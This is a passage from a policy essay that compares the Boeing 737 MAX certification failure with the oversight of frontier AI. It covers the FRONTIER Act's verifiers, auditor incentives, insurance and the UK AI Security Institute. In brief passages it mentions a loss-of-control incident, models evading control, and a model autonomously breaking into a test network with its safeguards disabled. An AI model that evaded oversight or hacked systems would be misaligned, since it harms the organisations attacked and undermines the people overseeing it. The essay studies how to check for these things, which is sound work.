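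Boeing employees also identified relevant risks in MCAS. In 2015 an employee acting for the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could set it off. After a test flight in 2016, an employee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation. Colleagues discounted these concerns, which never reached the FAA. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign. The chief project engineer later told investigators that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly.

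This is Thompson's problem of many hands, made worse because the person who signed the decision lacked information that his subordinates had. The FAA lacked information too. According to the Special Committee, it relied on what Boeing told it early in the project to decide which parts of the design needed its direct oversight. The House committee points out that Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA.

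### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

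Early attention focused on the pilots and the airline. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. But the captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200, and their manual did not mention MCAS.

The FAA reminded pilots of the runaway-stabiliser procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet. But grounding the MAX would have meant admitting that its certification was wrong. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

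### Who was responsible

Indonesia's investigators published their final report in October 2019. They listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, information missing from the manual, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, an incomplete maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency. The report is a good example of attribution because it identifies the manufacturer's failures without excusing anyone else.

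Ethiopia's interim report in March 2020 and final report in December 2022 both focused on MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the final report gave too little attention to the crew's performance. Ethiopia's investigators worked for the transport ministry of the government that owned the airline, and the NTSB is an agency of the country where the aircraft was built. These ties don't establish who was right, but an investigator can be too close to an operator as well as to a manufacturer.

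In a September 2020 report, the House committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The Special Committee, by contrast, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, but its mandate was to improve that process, not to find fault.

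The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process. It also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. If the FAA and Boeing followed the process and the FAA still certified a dangerous aircraft, the process was also at fault.

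In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to defer prosecution in return for $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator. Prosecutors then charged one of them, Mark Forkner, who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The jury decided only whether prosecutors had proved fraud, so the acquittal is weak evidence of who caused the crashes, though it does show how hard it is to convict one employee for a failure spread across a company.

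In 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal. The Justice Department then negotiated a settlement and asked the judge to dismiss the case. He did so in November 2025 but said he disagreed, as Wicho (2025) reports in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*.

In September 2026, a $444.5 million compensation fund was about to begin paying the victims' estates an average of about $1.3 million per victim, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026). Juries have awarded much more in individual lawsuits, including $29 million in Illinois to the family of a UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

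### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It keeps delegation but tries to make the manufacturer's knowledge available to the FAA:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve the employees who act for it, and managers may not interfere with their work.
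- The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave.
- Manufacturers must adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks.

The disclosure rule addresses the failure most directly, because four employees knew about the ten-second test and no rule required them to disclose it. Stricter audits of their compliance would therefore not have helped.

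According to HSToday, the FAA itself made the findings on the design changes when it recertified the MAX in November 2020. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A regulator that takes testing back from a manufacturer therefore also has to control who briefs the participants and who is present.

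The FAA has since expanded delegation again. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some newly built MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternating weeks. In mid-2026 two of the 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general were still open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, as Boeing did when it added MCAS to the 737.

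### The case for delegation

Delegation coexisted with a very good safety record. US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger fatality in that period. The Special Committee noted that the fatality rate fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. It warned that dismantling delegation could put these gains at risk, and said that Canada and Europe also delegate.

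This is good evidence that delegation is compatible with safe flying, but weaker evidence about the quality of certification, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect the fatality rate. The figures cover US airlines, so they exclude the 346 deaths on Indonesian and Ethiopian flights, although the FAA had certified both aircraft. The House committee argues that the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

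A better defence is that delegation may not have been the main cause. The Special Committee found that the FAA reviewed the flight control system, including MCAS, itself for several years before delegating the work, and that FAA pilots tested MCAS in flight. The FAA still missed the danger because its rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure with a human error, and because it did not have Boeing's most worrying results. More FAA staff reading the same incomplete documents might well have reached the same conclusion.

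### From aircraft to AI

AI developers have an even larger advantage in knowledge. They hold the training data, the internal test results and the unreleased versions of their models, and an outsider may not know what to ask for. OpenAI, for example, selected the first transcripts it gave METR. Developers should therefore have to volunteer bad results as well as answer the regulator's questions, and the employees who find those results need a protected way to report them.

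*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes aviation software as a model for AI. Aviation's DO-178C standard requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life so that auditors can trace it. Kierans and colleagues argue that the standard has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. The MAX shows the limits of such documentation, since Boeing repeatedly recorded the ten-second test but the FAA never saw the records.

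As with MCAS, an AI system's powers can grow after it is tested. A developer can test a model as a chatbot and later let it run code, spend money or work unsupervised. Each new permission can make an old error more harmful, so each should trigger new tests. A developer that relies on a person to stop a misbehaving agent also assumes that the person will react in time. Testers should check this with ordinary users who are busy with other things, because even Boeing's test pilot needed more than ten seconds to react.

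The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. Certifying the MAX took five years, and Boeing had amended the 737's certificate only 13 times in half a century, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Aircraft engineers agree on how to test for stalls and broken parts, but there is no comparable agreement on how to show that a general-purpose model will not deceive its users. The 737's speed trim system had accumulated 200 million flight hours before Boeing added MCAS. A new model has no service record, although testers can run thousands of copies of it at once, which is impossible with an aircraft. Kierans and colleagues cite work in which aviation's methods for analysing failures found hazards in machine learning, but those methods needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

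These differences make delegation harder to justify for AI. The FAA intended delegation for well-understood, low-risk designs, and does not let company employees approve unproven technology. Much of a frontier model is unproven. A regulator that applied the FAA's rule would have to run most of the important tests itself, or find people outside the developer who could.

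## The FRONTIER Act and private verifiers paid by developers

In July 2026 six members of Congress, three from each party, proposed the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would continually check the largest developers. Each developer would choose and pay its own IVO.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea, called "regulatory markets". A government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, which devise their own technical rules and compete for customers. Every company in the industry has to buy oversight from one of them. The government then concentrates on supervising the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any whose customers miss the target.

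Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues for a version called "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme for IVOs, while a California bill, SB 813, failed.

Supporters argue that private verifiers would understand the technology better than a government agency and could change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the second argument in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praising the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom adds that competition would lead verifiers to improve their methods.

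Competition improves a service in the ways its customers care about. A developer may care most about a quick and lenient verifier, so the government has to be able to tell when a verifier is too lenient. It could compare accident rates for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to count. But catastrophes caused by frontier models would be rare, so a careless verifier could have a perfect record for years. The government would have to judge the quality of the verifier's work directly, which requires much of the expertise it hoped private verifiers would provide.

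### Which companies the bill covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, places more duties on larger developers. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

| Category | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model or begun to train one | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
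| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessments |

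A developer needs an IVO only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold. A start-up that had spent $20 billion but had hardly any sales would therefore not need one, however capable its models were. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Preventing the Under Secretary from lowering them is a mistake if training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model might then need fewer than 10^26 operations.

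The FRONTIER Act's incident rules are stronger than the state laws that applied to the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under the bill, though it does not define "loss of control". One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the attack as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, press release, 2026).

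### How much risk is acceptable

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A diagnostic system that harmed patients one at a time would fall outside the definition.

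Mitigation is acceptable when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Read as a calculation, the condition is:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens

Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm would be $50 billion, so the model would pass. A $10 million safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $25 billion in expected harm, but because the model would pass without it, the IVO would have no ground under the definition to call the developer's mitigation inadequate.

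American negligence law has a better test for this case. In a 1947 judgment, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under Hand's test, leaving out the $10 million safeguard would be careless no matter how useful the model was.

Under the bill's test, verifiers also forecast economic benefits, which has little to do with testing models for danger. An optimistic enough forecast could justify almost any risk. The people who benefit also may not be the ones who bear the risk, and a single total hides that difference.

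### Audits and assessments

The annual audit of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The audit is useful for catching broken promises, but a developer that promised very little could pass easily.

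The IVO assesses whether the framework and the developer's actual precautions are adequate. The assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold an unfavorable one from the government. Within 14 days, the developer must describe how it will correct any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that plan, and the developer must send the government its response and the IVO's opinion within 30 days of receiving the report.

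If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report it. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The developer may impose narrow security rules, but the IVO must describe any material limits on its access. These rights go well beyond the terms METR negotiated with OpenAI. Developers could redact the public version of a report, but the Under Secretary could inspect the original and decide whether a redaction was excessive.

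The FRONTIER Act does not forbid a company to punish employees for speaking frankly to an IVO, so the IVO's access to staff is less secure than it looks. Employees could report a critical safety incident to the government confidentially, but the bill has no section on whistleblowers. The June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, did have one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

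Developers could release a model without an IVO's approval. The bill itself doesn't require them to carry out an IVO's recommendations, but the Under Secretary would have to write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory. The penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to failures such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access or misleading the government. A developer that refused access for a year could owe $365 million, while one that gave full access, received a damning assessment and openly declined to act on it might owe nothing, unless the regulations required it to act or the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

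### Independence, licences and immunity

To license an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that it has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every part of its plan for assessing developers is adequate. The bill leaves the meaning of "independence" to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding sources. An IVO would report its funding and audit its own staff and leaders for conflicts.

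The ban on paying for a particular result applies to annual auditors, but the section on IVOs does not repeat it. Regulations could extend the ban to IVOs, but a developer could still end a flat-fee verifier's contract after a harsh report.

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on any of six grounds:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
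- A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified do not achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
- Its methods have become obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its obligations under the section on verification.

As an exception to the fourth ground, the IVO keeps its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give a verifier worried about its licence a reason to record problems in writing. But the threat of revocation works only if someone else discovers the failures that a lenient IVO leaves out. The threat is also weaker if there are only two or three IVOs, because revoking one licence could leave developers without a verifier.

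The bill would make an IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic risks that materialise from a model it assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost billions of dollars in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. The bill gives developers no equivalent protection.

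Some immunity is reasonable, because a small verifier could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and few organisations would accept work that might bankrupt them after an honest mistake. These reasons justify a cap on damages, or immunity for ordinary carelessness, but not immunity for a verifier that deliberately falsifies a report.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the power that makes a body a safety regulator in the strict sense. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

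The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent, and would have ten days to request a hearing. The developer would see the evidence, and the Secretary would have to show that it was adequate. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding.

The procedure gives developers disclosure and a hearing, but the official who issued the order also decides the hearing. Apart from constitutional challenges, courts could not review the order until it became final. A delay of several weeks is defensible when many lives may be at risk. A hearing decided by an official outside the Secretary's control would be fairer, especially because the Secretary is a political appointee who may want to help or hurt a particular company.

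This procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would make the federal government depend on one Secretary's willingness to act.

### Progress in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and in September it was still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

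Industry critics of the June draft objected to its auditing and data-sharing requirements, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent AI auditing, praised the revised version for its stronger auditing provisions and narrower limits on state law.

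On 15 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the bill. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Days earlier OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules that included evaluations before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Its request for these evaluations went beyond what the bill requires.

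OpenAI also stands to gain from the bill, which would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. A single national standard is cheaper to follow than several state laws, and a developer that has to be audited would rather choose the auditor.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

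They randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants in their sample for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. Each of the 233 plants received a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of taking proper measurements. Independent technical staff also repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

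Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine solid particles in the air. The true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose or pay them. That makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest or incompetent auditors.

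The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might achieve little if the plant could still choose its auditor, or if nobody repeated the measurements.

### How well the experiment applies to AI

An IVO would face similar financial pressure, and probably stronger, because it could not easily replace one of a handful of very large developers, while a pollution auditor in Gujarat could replace a lost customer from among hundreds of plants. The same auditors also behaved differently under different incentives, which is a reason to doubt that strict professional qualifications would be enough.

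The biggest difference is that particulate emissions can be measured against a numerical limit, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement at the same chimney with the same instrument. Two honest IVOs could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a disagreement would not prove that either had lied. Back-checks would work better on narrower questions. A second team could run the same hacking test on the same version of a model, or check whether the developer had given the first team all the records it requested.

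The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary require an additional assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. But the Under Secretary does not have to use this power, and the bill does not require a different IVO to do the work. Requiring a random share of assessments to be repeated by a different organisation would bring the bill much closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

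Random assignment would also be less effective with so few participants. If there were three IVOs and five developers, every IVO could expect to be assigned to every developer again. An IVO might also go easy on a developer its staff hoped to work for. The Gujarat reforms made auditors less dependent on individual plants, but an IVO could still depend on the AI industry as a whole.

Better reports will not reduce risk unless someone acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that broke a fixed limit. But under the FRONTIER Act, a truthful report of inadequate precautions might lead only to another exchange of letters, unless the danger was imminent.

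### Separating the verifier from the developer

The most direct remedy is for the government to assign an IVO to each developer. The developer could then not choose a lenient verifier or dismiss a strict one. But a minister who disliked a company could assign it a hostile verifier, and some IVOs may lack the expertise to assess a particular model. A random draw among the qualified IVOs, with a right to object to a specific conflict of interest, would largely solve both problems. Verifiers would no longer compete for developers' business, though they could still compete for licences on the quality of their methods.

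Under a pooled fee, every covered developer would pay into a fund, and the government would pay the IVOs from it. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so Congress could extend that mechanism. The government would have to set a rate, and IVOs would do less thorough work if it were too low. A pool would also do little by itself if developers could still choose their verifier, because a lenient IVO would attract more work.

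Rotation limits how long a verifier can work for one developer. American accounting rules require the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years, and EU rules generally require large listed companies to change audit firms after ten. A verifier that must leave has less reason to please the developer, and its successor may notice what it missed. But each new team has to learn the developer's systems. Ten years is too long for frontier AI, while annual rotation would leave verifiers too little time to know a company well. Rotating the people every two or three years and assigning firms at random would be a reasonable compromise.

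In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), the accountant Jim Germer draws a similar lesson from financial auditing. He argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. None of the three remedies above would provide those records. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it has no general requirement that developers record the reasons for their safety decisions as they make them.

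AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, took a lighter approach, under which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency that would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct. A public register would make it easier to trace auditors with a history of poor work, but it would not change who chose or paid them. Registration should therefore accompany the stronger remedies. The FRONTIER Act might let states require registration, since it limits new state duties on developers but not on their auditors.

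### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers' essay, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance for the harm they might cause. An insurer would inspect the developer before selling it a policy, charge more for greater risk, and refuse cover if the risk was too high. The developer would still choose and pay its inspector, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money.

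This is an advantage over an IVO with legal immunity. It works best for harms that are common enough for insurers to estimate and small enough for them to pay for. Car insurers have millions of accidents to study, but there is almost no record of catastrophic losses caused by frontier models, so an insurer might charge far too little or refuse to cover the worst risks.

Policy limits weaken the incentive further. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and the insurer's liability stopped at $1 billion. The expected harm to society would be $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss would be only $1 million. The insurer would have little financial reason to demand a $10 million precaution, even if it eliminated the danger.

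The United States faced a version of this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared pool if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. The law also caps the industry's total liability. A shared pool could be valuable in AI because it gives companies a reason to care about their competitors' safety. But with only a few developers, a single catastrophe could exhaust the pool, and the public would bear the remaining losses.

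Insurers also pay only when the developer is legally liable. If victims cannot prove fault or trace an attack to a particular model, the insurer pays nothing and has less reason to insist on safety. It may even prefer that the developer not investigate an accident too closely. For moderate losses, insurance would be a useful addition to safety assessments, but it cannot replace them for the catastrophes the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent.

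### Checks that a public body should run

Private verifiers could share the work with governments. *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide which checks on AI governments should run themselves. It looks at how dangerous the product was, how sensitive the information was, and how expensive it was to verify a company's claims.

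They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. These tests can expose a developer's most valuable secrets, and their results may help an attacker. Private firms could audit a company's management and security, as auditors already do in many industries. They could also run "black-box" tests, in which the tester sends a model questions or tasks and sees only its responses. A public body would supervise these firms.

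This division avoids some of the conflict of interest where a false result would do the most harm, but it is expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences. IVOs could more easily afford such staff.

The government would still need many of the same experts under the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether an IVO's tests are adequate before licensing it, and later recognise when those tests have become obsolete. The bill allows only 180 days to write the licensing rules. Officials who could not run a serious test themselves would have to rely on applicants to explain what makes a test good, much as the FAA relied on Boeing to explain MCAS.

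## The UK AI Security Institute and the proposal for a separate regulator

Britain already employs the kind of experts that American officials would need under the FRONTIER Act. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but it can do so only when developers agree. Campaigners and parliamentary committees want Britain to create legal powers over frontier AI, and it would have to decide whether AISI or a separate regulator should hold them.

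### Testing by consent

The government set up AISI in November 2023, the same month that leading developers agreed at an international summit to give it early access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says AISI has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. Taxpayers fund AISI, so unlike the pollution auditors of Gujarat, it doesn't need to please the companies it checks to get paid. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

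Cooperation between AISI and OpenAI made GPT-5 safer. According to the think tank CEPA, AISI found more than twelve flaws that people could have exploited to make biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. OpenAI received this expert help for free.

But in 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access despite the summit agreement. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still describe AISI's access as under threat.

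AISI publishes much of its work, including reports, benchmarks and the software it uses for testing. In June 2026 it announced it was making more of its research software freely available. Outsiders can therefore check its methods, but they cannot repeat a test on a model that the developer has not released.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

AISI's best-known test of 2026 used Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network that a model tries to break into). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range with weak defences. AISI then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

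OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

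Twelve runs are enough to rule out luck. If the model's true success rate were *p*, and the runs were independent, the chance of succeeding every time would be:

*p*¹²

This falls below 5 percent when *p* is less than about 0.78, so the model can probably break into this network at least three times out of four.

The result is weaker evidence about other networks, because a setup error gave the model a head start and the simulation had no security team watching for intruders. AISI also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which was reasonable because it wanted to know what the model could do if they failed. To judge the danger from the public version, someone would also have to measure how often the safeguards fail.

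Whether OpenAI should sell the model depends on how much risk the public should accept in return for the benefits, and on who would bear the risk. Even a perfect test could not settle that, and AISI has no authority to make the decision. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the test, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now. This was sensible advice, but it left the work to the organisations that might be attacked.

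### What AISI cannot require

AISI cannot compel a developer to provide a model or disclose an incident, and it cannot stop a release. If OpenAI had disagreed about the GPT-5 vulnerabilities, it could have released the model without fixing them. AISI could have objected publicly, but it would have risked losing access to the next model.

In October 2026, AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to help the industry develop good practices that could later inform formal standards (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Developers have less to fear from a tester that takes this approach, but a reluctant company can ignore its advice.

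The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, considers AISI's technical ability world-class but thinks its work is too little connected to enforcement. To fill that gap, it wants a dedicated regulator that would compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

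### The change from safety to security

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on threats such as cyber-attacks, weapons and crime. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

*AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes that the government previously defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm, whether accidental or deliberate. "Security" suggests a narrower concern with deliberate harm. In a Commons debate in December 2025, an MP criticised the change from "safety" to "security" and argued that the two should be given equal importance (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate*, 2025).

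AISI continued to study accidents and loss of control, including the risks of autonomous systems. In November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about these risks. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

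The change still shows how little formal independence AISI has. Ministers changed its mission without needing a vote in Parliament, and another government could change it again. If AISI became a regulator without leaving its department, it would score 0 on Gilardi's index of formal independence, like other regulators run by ministries.

The directors' warning is some evidence that AISI is independent in practice, but it isn't very strong, because Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and quoted it in support of his own policy. A harder test would be whether AISI could publish a finding that embarrassed the prime minister.

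In early 2026 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. This let AISI take its research directly to the prime minister. But an adviser who helps make AI policy would find it awkward to publish evidence that the policy had failed.

Ties to industry matter too. In 2024 a Lords committee recommended better governance and transparency at AISI to help guard against regulatory capture (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024). In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised a conflict of interest at a different public body, the research funder ARIA. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety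 and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked whether some conflicts were too serious for officials to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. A regulator of a few large developers would need to settle this question before it hired anyone, because almost every decision would affect a past or future employer of its staff.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October 2026. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from four large developers, and finally from AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its first report, published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

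1. No definition of acceptable harms and levels of risk.
2. No legal power to obtain models for testing.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and internal use before release.
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory incident reporting.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
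9. Inadequate liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) makes recommendations on all ten. The committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI relies on, but warns that cooperation cannot guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a developer disagree about a model's safety.

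The first gap affects most of the others. It is hard to halt deployment fairly if nobody has said how much risk is too much, because a developer could not know in advance whether its model would pass. The committee gives the final decision about acceptable risk to the government, which is accountable to Parliament. This is better than leaving it to AISI's researchers, who can estimate the probability of a disaster but have no special authority to decide whether the public should accept that risk.

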